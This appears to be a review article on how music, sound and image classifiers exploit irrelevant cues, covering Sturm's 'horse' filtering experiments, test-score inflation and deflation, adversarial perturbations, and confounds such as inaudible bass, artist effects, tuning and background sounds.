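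Some of the mistakes already looked odd. Across ten repetitions with different training data, AdaBFFs mislabelled ten of the 100 disco excerpts, each the same way every time, and SRCAM did this with twelve. Sturm excuses several of these mistakes because GTZAN's label was doubtful. But AdaBFFs always labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock, and SRCAM always labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" as hip hop.

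For the filtering test, Sturm trained both systems on all of GTZAN. He split a recording into 94 frequency channels between 110 Hz and about 9 kHz, switched each channel on or off, and added back the bass below 110 Hz. Both systems had labelled "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, as country. With different filters, he got AdaBFFs to give it each of the ten genre labels, and SRCAM to give it every label except metal and rock. He found similar behaviour with songs by Megadeth and Bell Biv DeVoe, and even with a blues excerpt from the training data.

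Some of these filters were severe. With most channels on, AdaBFFs output disco, pop, reggae and rock, and SRCAM output disco, jazz, pop and reggae. The remaining labels apparently required filters that silenced half the channels or more, which is well beyond what a tone control does. Sturm judged by ear that no person would confuse the genres in this way, but he ran no formal listening test of the filtered excerpts, and he knew what he was listening to, which makes degraded sound easier to recognise. His judgement is plausible for the milder filters because, as he points out, people recognise these genres on AM radio as well as on FM.

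The same paper also used a formal listening test to check whether people agreed with the systems' confident labels. Sturm randomly combined loops from a music-making program, four at a time, and kept combinations that a system rated as highly typical of a genre. Twenty people who had correctly labelled ten real excerpts then heard twenty of these combinations, ten chosen by each system. On average, they agreed with the system on 1.85 of the twenty, when chance would give 2. The systems' high confidence therefore did not predict how listeners would label this material. But the material was unlike anything in the systems' training data, so the result is weaker evidence about real songs.

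A year later, Sturm (2013), in *Evaluating music emotion recognition*, filtered the input of a version of SRCAM that separated happy songs from sad ones. The classifier was weak, with an average accuracy of 65% over the two classes, but it labelled all four segments of the Jackson 5's "ABC" happy and all eight segments of Live's "Lightning Crashes" sad, in agreement with the tags that people had chosen. One filter per song reversed all twelve labels. In every segment of "Lightning Crashes", the happy training examples fitted the filtered version better than the sad ones had fitted the original. Sturm again relied on his own listening, and the claim that the label should stay the same is weaker here because a recording's mood can depend on its sound as well as its notes.

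Sturm argued that if spectral features inevitably make a system react to filtering, that counts against using them for the task. He also doubted that adding filtered copies to the training data would solve the problem, because this might make the labels more stable but would not guarantee that the system had stopped relying on something unrelated to the music.

### Clever Hans

Sturm compared such systems to Clever Hans, a horse in Germany at the turn of the twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. According to Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, people tended to bow slightly as they asked Hans a question and straighten up when he reached the right count. Hans had learned to start tapping at the first movement and stop at the second. He failed when he wore a blindfold or when nobody present knew the answer.

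*A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) defines a "horse" as a system that appears to perform a human feat but actually uses irrelevant characteristics of the data that happen to correlate with the right answers. The method changes those characteristics without changing the music, then checks whether the system still scores as well. Sturm tried it on three music systems in two experiments. According to Kereliuk and colleagues, one experiment applied random mild filters to the test recordings until a system's score became perfect or no better than chance, and the other made each system apply each of its labels to the same pieces of music.

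Sturm did not mean "horse" as an insult. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), a discussion thread for a music information retrieval conference, he wrote that a horse can still be useful if the application can tolerate its reliance on a confound. Someone who only wants to sort a collection that resembles GTZAN may not care how the system does it.

The comparison works best when the experimenter can identify the cue. One of Sturm's systems classified seven ballroom rhythms with 88% accuracy. In its dataset, each rhythm tended to have its own tempo, so a system that measured tempo could score well without recognising any rhythmic pattern. Sturm and colleagues could reduce such a system's accuracy to chance, or make it perfect, by changing the tempo by at most 6%.

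A filter would probably not have exposed this. According to the formula in *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016), the system's features depend on how much the MFCCs of one frame differ from those of a later frame. A fixed filter leaves these differences unchanged as far as the constant-offset rule holds, so the system is largely immune to equalisation. A classifier can therefore pass a filter test and still be what Sturm calls a "horse", a system that appears to do its task but relies on irrelevant cues.

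The blindfold comparison is less exact for the filter experiments. A blindfold is a single change, chosen in advance and applied to every question, so its equivalent would be one filter applied to every recording. Sturm instead looked for filters that produced particular wrong answers. A blindfold also removes only information irrelevant to arithmetic, while a filter alters everything in the recording, including whatever a competent classifier would use.

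### Making a test score go up or down

In *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014) turned the search for filters into a formal procedure and had listeners check the results. They chose the task of detecting whether a recording contains singing, which has a fairly objective answer. They took recordings from three public collections, corrected the labels by listening, and made sure no artist appeared in both the training and test data.

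They question whether the benchmark score is valid. They call a score valid if it is good exactly when the system's true performance is high, and if it ranks any two systems in the order of their true performance. True performance is the expected result over all recordings of the kind the system was trained on. They argue that the score is not valid if harmless changes to the test set can move it from one extreme to the other while the system stays the same.

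A harmless change, or "irrelevant transformation", must meet two conditions. People must judge each recording the same way before and after the change, as containing singing or not, though they may well hear a difference. The change must also cause no covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the test recordings' features must stay the same.

The filters split the sound into 96 channels and turn down a random selection of them. No channel loses more than 20 dB, which leaves it at least a hundredth of its power, so these filters are gentler than the on/off filters of 2012. Gouyon and colleagues lower a system's score with a procedure they call deflation:

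1. Start with the unfiltered test set.
2. Find the recordings that the system currently labels correctly.
3. Draw a new random filter and apply it to the original versions of those recordings.
4. Run the system again, and go back to step 2 unless its score is now no better than a random guesser's.

Inflation works the same way, except that it filters the recordings the system currently mislabels and stops when the score is nearly perfect. In both procedures, a recording keeps its filter once the system gives the answer the experimenters want, and the others get new ones.

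The random guesser answers "vocals" with some fixed probability, whatever the recording. Deflation stops when at least one such guesser would have more than a 1% chance of equalling or beating the system on both classes. This can happen after only a few answers change. The smallest collection, CAL500, has only 58 recordings without singing, or 29 in each half if the halves are equal. SRCAM classified about 16 of those 29 correctly. If 12 of those correct answers become wrong, deflation stops even if SRCAM's answers on vocal recordings stay the same.

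The three systems respond to filters for different reasons. SVMBFFs computes a weighted sum of the means and standard deviations of 17 features, 13 of which are MFCCs. A filter shifts the MFCC means by fixed amounts, so their contribution to the sum changes by the same amount for every recording. A single filter therefore pushes all recordings towards "vocals" or all of them towards "non-vocals", correcting some errors and causing others. The search avoids this limitation because it can use different filters for different recordings. VQMM replaces each frame's MFCCs with the nearest of 75 stored patterns and analyses which patterns follow which. A filter moves every frame by the same vector, which can change the nearest pattern in many frames at once. SRCAM, which is adapted from the genre system, measures fluctuations in each channel, and a filter changes their strength.

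Gouyon and colleagues trained and tested each system on every combination of training and test parts, 24 in all. Deflation reduced all 24 to the level of random guessing. The table shows the effect of inflation. The F-score is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the system's "vocals" labels that are correct and R (recall) is the share of vocal recordings that it labels "vocals". Each figure in the table is the average of this score and the equivalent one for "non-vocals".

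| System | CAL500 (502 recordings) | MagTag5k (2,349) | MSD24k (1,677) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMBFFs | 0.70 → 1.0 | 0.82 → 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.86 → 0.93 to 0.99 |
| VQMM | 0.75 → 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.95 to 0.96 |
| SRCAM | 0.76 → 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.86 → 0.99 |

Gouyon and colleagues could also make either system in a pair beat the other. They set aside the recordings on which only the favoured system was right, then kept filtering the rest until the difference was statistically significant. Significance depended only on the recordings where exactly one of the two systems was right. With 20 such recordings, the favoured system has to be the correct one on at least 16. They tried all 48 combinations of system pair, favoured system and test set, and succeeded every time.

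In the listening test, 152 people heard original and filtered versions of sixteen 30-second clips, eight of which had singing. They correctly judged whether a clip had singing about 98% of the time, and filtering had no significant effect. Half the listeners heard all the filtered clips before any of the originals, so they could not have recognised the singing from memory, and they scored 98.4% on the filtered clips. The other half heard the originals first and scored 97.5% on them. Sixteen clips are a small sample of the filtered recordings, but the first condition seems to hold for singing. As Gouyon and colleagues note, it would not hold for a label such as "lo-fi".

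### What the search proves

Deflation retries filters on each recording until one produces an error, so it doesn't measure how much damage a typical filter does. Let x be a recording with correct label y, and let T be a filter from the permitted set. The average-case error is the probability that the classifier's answer F(Tx) differs from y for a randomly chosen x and T. The worst-case error is the share of recordings for which at least one permitted filter causes a wrong answer. A search with a limited number of tries gives an error rate between the two.

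Suppose that each random filter flips a correct answer with probability p, independently of the other filters. After k tries, the share of answers that have flipped at least once is

1 - (1 - p)ᵏ

| Chance that one filter flips the answer | After 10 tries | After 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

If p is 5%, a system that starts with 85% of its answers right falls to 51% after ten rounds. Gouyon and colleagues plot ten rounds for SVMBFFs on MSD24k, where it started at about 0.85. Their result is therefore compatible with filters that each do little harm on average, but also with much more harmful ones, because the number of rounds alone doesn't determine p.

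People would also do badly under this procedure. If a listener gave wrong answers to 2% of clips at random, through lapses of attention, thirty rounds would produce at least one wrong answer on 45% of the clips. The listeners in the experiment heard each filtered clip only once, whereas the systems were given a new filter after every answer the experimenters didn't want. Repeated tries also make it easy to inflate the score of a very bad classifier. A system that tossed a coin for each new version of a recording would label 99.9% of recordings correctly at least once in ten tries.

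Assuming independence overestimates how many answers the search would flip. A system's answers flip easily for recordings near its decision boundary, and may never flip for others. If the answers for half of the recordings flip on 10% of tries and the rest never flip, the average is still 5%, but thirty tries flip only 48% of the answers. Inflation to 0.99 therefore shows that for nearly every recording SRCAM got wrong, some mild filter made its answer correct. Deflation shows less, because it stopped at chance accuracy and left many correct answers unchanged.

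The objection is stronger against the claim that the original score is invalid. The score on an ordinary test set estimates average performance because nobody chose the recordings by looking at the system's answers, whereas deflation does choose them that way. Someone could get the same effect without filters by going through a large music library and keeping only the songs that the system mislabels. The system would score zero on that selection, but this would not show that the original score was a bad estimate.

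The reversed rankings have the same weakness, because the procedure keeps every disagreement that favours one system and retries the rest. It would make one of two equally good systems look better if their errors varied with the filter. Rankings can also be unreliable without filtering. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, randomly split 698 ballroom recordings into training and test sets 1,000 times. The better of two simple statistical models beat the best nearest-neighbour classifier in only about three in five splits.

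The search does prove that these systems' answers depended on more than whether someone was singing. The songs and correct labels stayed the same, but the score ranged from chance level to nearly perfect depending on the equaliser settings. The original score alone was therefore not enough to infer that a system had learned to detect singing. It could still have predicted quite well how the system would do on other recordings from the same collection. Gouyon and colleagues similarly say that their method tests what the systems learned and does not predict how they would perform in the real world.

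They go further and suggest that the systems had probably learned some confounding variable. They imagine, for example, a dataset in which all vocal recordings are loud and all the others quiet, so that a loudness meter would get a perfect score. But sensitivity to filters doesn't prove that a system has learned a confound. A detector might use the spectral peaks of the voice itself, which are relevant, and still fail when a filter shifts them, much as people misidentify an isolated vowel. Proving a confound requires finding it, as Sturm did with tempo and later work did with inaudible low frequencies in GTZAN.

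Changing the test set can also expose a confound, without any filtering. All 100 pop excerpts in GTZAN come from four artists, so a system that recognises the artist can appear to recognise pop. Kereliuk and colleagues removed duplicates and distorted files from GTZAN and split it so that no artist appeared in both training and test data. Their classifiers' accuracy fell from 68–81% to 40–50%. In a reply to Sturm's post, Thibault Langlois, one of Gouyon's co-authors, suggested a broader version of this test. He wrote that a system is less likely to be a horse if it trains on a very large collection and still scores well on an unrelated one.

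### Was there a covariate shift?

Gouyon and colleagues needed to show that their filters had not simply made the test set unlike the training set. To do so, they took 100,000 random frames from each and trained simple linear classifiers to tell which set a frame came from. If the two sets have the same distribution, no classifier can do this better than chance. The measure of divergence is

d = 2 × (1 - e₁ - e₂)

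where e₁ and e₂ are the best classifier's error rates on training frames and on test frames. It is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. They then added an allowance for the limited sample, which gives an upper bound.

| Collection | Unfiltered test set (two trials) | After inflation | After deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL500 | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
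| MagTag5k | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MSD24k | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Gouyon and colleagues conclude that the bounds were essentially the same with and without filtering. That is fair for five of the six filtered sets, but deflation raised the bound for MSD24k by about half. The bounds are also coarse. For linear classifiers with the 13 to 17 features per frame that SVMBFFs and VQMM use, the allowance alone would be about 0.2, which is most of the lowest figures in the table. Gouyon and colleagues call the linear classifiers weak and tried only ten, so they could have missed a difference that a stronger classifier would find.

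Testing single frames makes a shift even harder to detect, because a filter's effect is small compared with the variation from one moment of music to the next. Suppose the level in some band varies between frames with a standard deviation of 10 dB, and a filter lowers it by 3 dB. The best threshold then distinguishes filtered from unfiltered frames with only 56% accuracy, which gives d = 0.24. But SVMBFFs uses averages over thirty seconds. If these vary between recordings with a standard deviation of 3 dB, the best threshold detects the same filter with 69% accuracy, and d is 0.77.

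Even a perfect test of this kind would miss the most important change, which is in the relation between features and labels, because it ignores the labels. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for every vocal recording and 0 for every other, and the two classes are equally large. If someone filters the recordings so that the values swap, the test set still contains as many ones and zeros as before. The divergence is zero, but the accuracy of a classifier that uses this feature falls from 100% to 0%. Deflation tends to produce such swaps, because it filters vocal recordings until they resemble non-vocal ones to the system, and vice versa, so it can leave the distribution of the features nearly unchanged.

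So the second condition does not show that the filtered test sets were fair samples of the kind of data the systems were trained on. The listening test supports the narrower claim that people gave the same answers to the filtered recordings and the systems did not, which is enough to establish that the systems depend on equalisation.

A different experiment would measure the average case, such as how often ordinary effects change the answers of current models. The experimenters would choose a set of filters before looking at any answers, apply each one to the whole test set, and report how accuracy falls as the filters get stronger, for both people and classifiers.

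### Perturbations computed from the network

Random search is an inefficient way to find a worst case. An attacker who knows a neural network's weights can calculate which small change to each input value would most raise the probability of a chosen wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown that such changes could make image classifiers fail even when they were too small to see, and Kereliuk and colleagues applied the idea to music.

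Their attack slightly changes every value of the spectrogram to make the network more likely to give the target label. Because neighbouring frames overlap, most altered spectrograms do not correspond to any real sound, so the attack converts the result to a waveform and back to get a spectrogram that a recording can have. If the change exceeds a set limit, the attack then shrinks it. It repeats these steps up to 100 times, stopping early if the network gives the target label with a chosen confidence, usually 90%.

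The attack alters the recording in ways that a fixed equaliser setting cannot. A fixed setting applies one gain per frequency to the whole recording, or 513 gains for these networks. The attack can change each of the 513 values separately in each of the roughly 1,300 frames of a thirty-second excerpt. This gives it more than 600,000 adjustable numbers, although the overlap between frames restricts how they can combine.

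In earlier work, Kereliuk and colleagues made a network assign any genre label to the same music, using perturbations with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.8 dB, or about 0.2% of the music's power. They describe the distortion as audible but very minor, and say that the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and style stayed the same. Like Sturm in 2012, they relied on their own listening.

The signal-to-noise ratio is a poor way to compare this attack with equalisation. Turning a whole recording up by 0.4 dB, which hardly anyone would notice, also produces a difference signal 26.8 dB below the original. Turning it down by 20 dB gives a ratio of about 1 dB, although only the loudness has changed. A filter can therefore be a large perturbation by this measure and still leave the music easy to recognise. A network that resists small computed perturbations may still fail when someone adjusts a tone control.

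Kereliuk and colleagues also compared their frame-by-frame network with the one that classified blocks of 100 frames, using ten genres of Latin music. Again, no artist appeared in both the training and test data. The block-based network is convolutional, so it applies the same small pattern detectors across the spectrogram. They designed the attack to make every answer wrong and allowed perturbations of almost any size.

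| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Mean signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Frame by frame, trained with adversarial examples | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, trained with adversarial examples | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

The convolutional network was much harder to fool. The attack failed more often, and the perturbations needed several hundred times as much power relative to the music. A perturbation 9.6 dB below the music has 11% of its power, which is no longer small, so some of the sounds that fooled this network may have been badly distorted. Kereliuk and colleagues had no explanation for the difference at the time.

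Training with adversarial examples lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings by seven or eight percentage points and gave almost no protection against attack. The researchers suggest there are so many possible adversarial examples that a network cannot learn to resist them all from a few. The training method may also partly explain the result. To save time, the researchers made each training example with a single step, which often confused the network but seldom made it confident in a wrong label. They then tested the network against the full attack of up to 100 steps. The experiment therefore does not show whether training with stronger attacks would have helped, and it did not test training with equalised recordings.

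## What do classifiers rely on that filtering disturbs?

To find out which cue a classifier uses, researchers change only one property of its input and check whether its answers change. They have found audio classifiers that depend on inaudible low frequencies, on the artist or album, on the exact tuning of the instruments, or on background noise. Image classifiers similarly depend on fine detail that people hardly see. However, a classifier can also fail because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data, so a fall in accuracy does not always identify the cue.

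### How an intervention identifies a cue

A property can correlate with the label in a dataset, as when one singer performs much of the reggae. If the training and test recordings both come from that dataset, the property predicts the label in both, and a classifier that uses it scores well. *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, 2019) describes two ways to break this link in the test set. Experimenters can choose different test recordings, for example by leaving out every artist who appears in the training data, or they can edit the recordings, for example by filtering out a range of frequencies. Editing lets them compare a classifier's answers on the same recordings before and after the change, but it can't remove the artist from a song.

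If changing a property of the sound lowers a classifier's accuracy, the classifier relied on that property or on something that changed along with it. The reverse experiment is to train a new classifier on that property alone. If the new classifier beats chance, the property carries information about the labels, although the original classifier may not have used it.

Removing a cue from only the test recordings can mislead, because accuracy may fall even if the cue never helped to identify the genre. Take a classifier that gives each recording the label of the most similar training recording, measuring dissimilarity as the sum of squared differences over several measurements. Suppose the relevant measurements contribute 4 for a training recording of the right genre and 9 for one of the wrong genre. A further measurement, unrelated to genre, is 1 for the right recording, 0 for the wrong one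 and 0.5 for the test recording. The totals are 4.25 and 9.25, so the classifier answers correctly. If an edit lowers the test recording's value for the unrelated measurement to -10, the totals become 125 and 109, and the classifier chooses the wrong genre.

### Inaudible sound in GTZAN

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, ran both kinds of experiment on the genre classifiers of Andén and Mallat, which had some of the highest scores on GTZAN. These classifiers use scattering features, computed by repeated wavelet filtering and averaging. The first-order features are the log levels of 85 frequency bands, and the second-order features measure how fast each level fluctuates. A support vector machine chooses a genre by comparing these features with those of selected training examples.

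Twelve of the feature extractor's 85 bands lie below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. To find out whether these bands were informative, the researchers gave only them to a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of tests, each to a single measurement. They split GTZAN in two ways. The first split was random, with three quarters of each genre used for training. For the second, they removed 70 duplicate or distorted recordings and divided the rest into 640 for training and 290 for testing, with no artist in both sets.

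The tree labelled 60.4% of the test recordings correctly in the random split, where guessing would give 10%. With the duplicates removed and the artists separated, it labelled only 22.5% correctly. The inaudible bands had therefore mostly helped the tree match recordings that were copies of each other or came from the same artist. The bands still had some relation to genre, since guessing would rarely label more than 14% of 290 recordings correctly.

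The researchers then tested whether the original classifiers used this content. They filtered only the test recordings, lowering everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 dB. They could not hear the difference. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the ten genres.

| Features | Random split | Random split, filtered | Artists separated | Artists separated, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
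| Mel spectrogram | 78.0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| First-order scattering | 79.2 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| Second-order scattering | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Third-order scattering | 83.6 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 53.2 |
| Time-frequency scattering | 87.2 | 62.4 | 68.5 | 55.1 |
| Adaptive time-frequency scattering | 85.6 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 44.5 |

A filter whose effect nobody on the team could hear lowered the first-order system's score by 48 percentage points in the random split. The system using mel spectrograms also scored lower, because these, unlike most, had bands below 20 Hz.

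The results with separated artists are harder to interpret, because the inaudible bands alone gave only 22.5% accuracy, yet filtering them out lowered the first-order system's accuracy by 33 points. Unfamiliar input may explain much of this loss. The support vector machine computes similarity from squared differences over all its measurements, as in the example above, so a large drop in 12 of them can outweigh useful information in the other 73. Retraining on filtered recordings would settle the matter. If accuracy returned to about 55%, the inaudible content was never necessary for that accuracy. The 2016 study recommends such filtering before training but does not report testing it.

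The filter also weakened some audible bass. It was a fifth-order Butterworth filter, a standard design whose cut deepens gradually towards low frequencies. A filter of this kind that removes 30 dB at 20 Hz also removes about 13 dB at 30 Hz and 3 dB at 40 Hz.

The 2019 study used a much sharper filter, which cut levels below 19 Hz by 60 dB and changed those above 20 Hz by at most 1 dB. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues trained 3,840 systems on GTZAN, one for each combination of 12 feature sets, eight learning algorithms and 40 random selections of training recordings. Systems with scattering features lost between 41% and 57% of their accuracy on average, depending on the features. The other systems, whose features mostly exclude such low frequencies, lost less than 4%. This is good evidence that the filter did not damage the audible music in a way that would confuse any classifier.

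Hip hop lost the least from the filter, about 5.5% of its accuracy, and jazz lost the most, at 37%. Very low frequencies do belong to some genres, such as hip hop with its deep kick drums, but if the systems had been using that bass, the filter should have harmed hip hop most.

Accuracy also fell by 28 points when the systems classified filtered versions of their training recordings, compared with 10 points for new recordings. The systems had apparently used the inaudible content, or something related to it such as overall energy, to recognise individual recordings. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues could not say what the content was or why it correlated with genre.

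### Artists and albums

A song's artist is often a good clue to its genre, and the sound of the recording can be a good clue to the artist. Songs on one album usually share a singer and instruments, but also a studio, microphones and a mastering engineer, who sets the final equalisation. If that equalisation is the same throughout the album, a classifier can learn to recognise the album by the constant offset the equalisation adds, and a new equaliser setting changes that offset.

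Such signatures are useful in GTZAN because its 1,000 excerpts come from at most 329 artists, according to *The GTZAN dataset* (2013). Bob Marley performs more than a third of the reggae excerpts. When Kereliuk and colleagues cleaned up the dataset and kept artists in the training data out of the test data, accuracy dropped by more than 30 percentage points in most genres.

Separating the artists usually means training a new system on different recordings, so part of the fall may come from easier or harder material. The 2019 study avoided this by testing each trained system twice, once on all of its test recordings and once only on those by artists absent from its training data. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. Across the 3,840 systems, a straight line described the relation well:

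accuracy on new artists ≈ 0.71 × accuracy on all artists + 0.03

A system that scored 60% on the full test set should therefore score about 46% on new artists. The loss depended heavily on genre. Accuracy fell by over half for blues, where all but one of the artists have more than ten excerpts each, but by less than 10% each for metal, classical and disco.

Separating the artists hardly changed the ranking of the systems, but the inaudible filter changed it a great deal. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.91 for separating the artists and 0.52 for the filter, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For systems with scattering features, doing both at once reduced performance by less than the sum of the separate losses. The two cues therefore overlap, as one would expect if recordings by the same artist share low-frequency content.

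New artists can also bring different music. Vatolkin, Rudolph and Weihs (2015), in *Evaluation of Album Effect for Feature Selection in Music Genre Recognition*, used songs from 120 albums to select the features that best identified each genre, then tested on other songs from those albums and on songs by other artists. With the other artists, the error rose from 5.0% to 11.9% for jazz and from 11.0% to 17.5% for soft rock, but fell slightly for rap and R&B. The researchers noticed afterwards that the original jazz albums were mainly American and the new ones mainly European, so a system could have made more errors on the new albums even if it had learned nothing about particular artists or studios.

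If the task is to recognise the artist, the artist's voice is a legitimate cue but the album's production is not. *Music Artist Classification with Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) calls reliance on production the producer effect and notes that splitting the data by album rather than by song exposes it. Some newer datasets include such precautions. *FMA* (2016), which introduced a large collection of freely licensed music, provides an official split that keeps each artist in only one part, though researchers do not always use it.

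### Tuning and tempo

Most electronic instruments tune the A above middle C to 440 Hz by default, while players of acoustic instruments may tune a little higher or lower. Tuning should not affect genre, but Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, showed that it affected a neural network's accuracy. They adapted a network already trained to tag songs, and taught it genres from GTZAN and from 8,000 clips of the FMA collection. They then shifted the pitch of the test recordings up or down by as much as five semitones, in steps of a quarter-semitone or less, without changing the tempo.

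The network labelled 88.0% of the unshifted GTZAN clips and 61.9% of the FMA clips correctly. Both figures are probably too high, because Qin and Lerch split the clips at random, so clips by the same artist could appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell as the pitch shift grew, as expected, since large shifts alter the instruments' timbre and can leave audible artefacts. Within this overall decline, accuracy peaked near every whole semitone and dipped by up to about 10 percentage points in between.

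This pattern is hard to explain except by tuning. A shift of half a semitone moves a 440 Hz note to 453 Hz, between two standard notes, while a shift of a whole semitone moves it to 466 Hz, the next standard note. If artefacts or altered timbre had caused the dips, a whole semitone should have done more harm than half a semitone. Qin and Lerch also checked with the developers of the pitch-shifting software that it did not treat whole semitones specially.

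Pop showed strong peaks and dips, and jazz hardly any. Qin and Lerch attribute the difference to electronic instruments, whose fixed tuning gives a network little variety to learn from. Music tuned between the standard notes would then be unfamiliar, which would make the network sensitive to tuning even if tuning did not help it distinguish genres. The experiment therefore shows that the network depended on tuning, but not that it used tuning as a clue to genre.

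The pattern disappeared when Qin and Lerch trained the network on pitch-shifted recordings, including some shifted by less than a semitone. They warn that shifting training recordings only by whole semitones, as is usual, could leave the dependence in place because it never produces music tuned between the standard notes.

Sturm found that a ballroom classifier relied on tempo, which does not depend on the spectrum. The system compares ten seconds of music with copies of itself at many different delays. At a steady 120 beats per minute, the difference is small when the delay is half a second, because each beat then coincides with the one before. Speeding the music up by 6% moves this small difference to a delay of 472 milliseconds, while equalisation leaves it at half a second.

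### Background sounds

Everyday sounds usually come with a background. If the training examples of coughing all have church bells behind them, a classifier may learn to respond to the bells. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) tested this in *SpurAudio* by mixing recordings from five public datasets, controlling the target sound and its background separately. They paired each type of target with four types of unrelated background, set 8 dB quieter than the target. Annotators then rejected mixtures in which, for example, the background drowned out the target or contained other events, which left 16,378 five-second clips.

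In each test, a classifier received a few labelled examples of several sounds and had to label new clips of the same sounds. In the matched condition, the new clips had the same kinds of background as the examples of their class. In the changed condition, the backgrounds overlapped between classes, so a cough might come with a siren from another sound's examples.

The classifiers used a neural network, the encoder, to compute an embedding for each clip. The simplest method averages the embeddings of each class's examples and assigns a new clip to the class with the nearest average. Another, called Proto-LP, labels all the new clips together, so that similar clips influence each other's labels. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, with five examples per class.

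| Encoder | Nearest average, matched | Nearest average, changed | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 | 71.9 | 61.2 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| ResNet12 | 79.3 | 68.9 | 60.8 | 57.7 |
| CLAP | 95.3 | 87.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| AudioMAE | 93.1 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| AST | 95.9 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7 | 85.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 |

Conv64 and ResNet12 are small networks that the researchers trained on SpurAudio. The others are large models already trained on other audio, including Qwen2-Audio, a seven-billion-parameter language model that accepts sound as input. With the nearest-average method, the large models were far more accurate than the small ones, but they lost nearly as much accuracy when the backgrounds changed, and AudioMAE lost more.

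Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested new clips with no background, to check whether changing the background did harm only by masking the target in a new way. Accuracy was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. A clean target should be easier to recognise, so the matched backgrounds had evidently been helping. Training on more examples could also make a classifier depend more on the background. With Conv64 and the nearest-average method, changing the background lowered accuracy by 2 points with one example per class and by 11 points with five.

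Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that backgrounds mainly change the length of an embedding vector and barely change its direction, so methods that ignore length should resist them. Their results for the large models do not support this well. Baseline++, which compares only directions, lost 9 to 12 points, about as much as the nearest-average method. Proto-LP's small losses may instead come from using all the new clips at once, which a system that must label each clip as it arrives cannot do. Having all the clips lets Proto-LP group coughs with other coughs even when the labelled examples are misleading.

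### Spatial frequency in images

Researchers have studied the same problem in image classifiers, often with larger datasets. An image also has a spectrum, whose frequencies describe how quickly brightness and colour vary across the picture. Low spatial frequencies form broad patches of light and dark, and high ones form fine texture and sharp edges. Removing some of these frequencies is equivalent to filtering a recording.

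Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They made one filtered version that kept only the lower frequencies, about 37% of the total, and another that removed a random 10% of the frequencies, the same ones from every image. The table gives a 200-layer network's error rates in percent.

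| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-frequency test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-frequency | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The low frequencies contain enough information to identify almost all the objects, since a network trained only on them misclassified just 7.1% of the images. A network trained on ordinary images misclassified 23.4% when the high frequencies were missing, so it had learned to depend on detail it did not need. A 92-layer network behaved almost identically, so greater depth did not help. On photographs of house numbers, the error rate rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

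Jo and Bengio infer that such networks learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. As with the singing detectors, sensitivity to a filter does not prove this, because the filter could have altered something relevant that the network relied on, such as the sharp outline of a wheel. They also judged by eye, without a formal test, that people could still recognise the filtered images.

Training on all three versions nearly eliminated the problem and raised the error on ordinary images by only 0.15 points. Jo and Bengio doubt that this network had learned the concepts any better, and suspect that a new kind of filter would make it fail again.

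Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand kinds of objects. A network that received only high frequencies, which are nearly invisible to people, still classified over 50% of the images correctly. Another classified over 30% correctly from low frequencies that looked like blobs of colour.

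They then added one wave pattern at a time to test images, to measure which frequencies different kinds of training protect against. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on images with random noise, or on adversarial examples, withstood high-frequency disturbances much better but low-frequency ones worse. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. In earlier work that Yin and colleagues cite, adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 86% to 55%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that methods which reduce reliance on high frequencies also make networks considerably less accurate on clean images.

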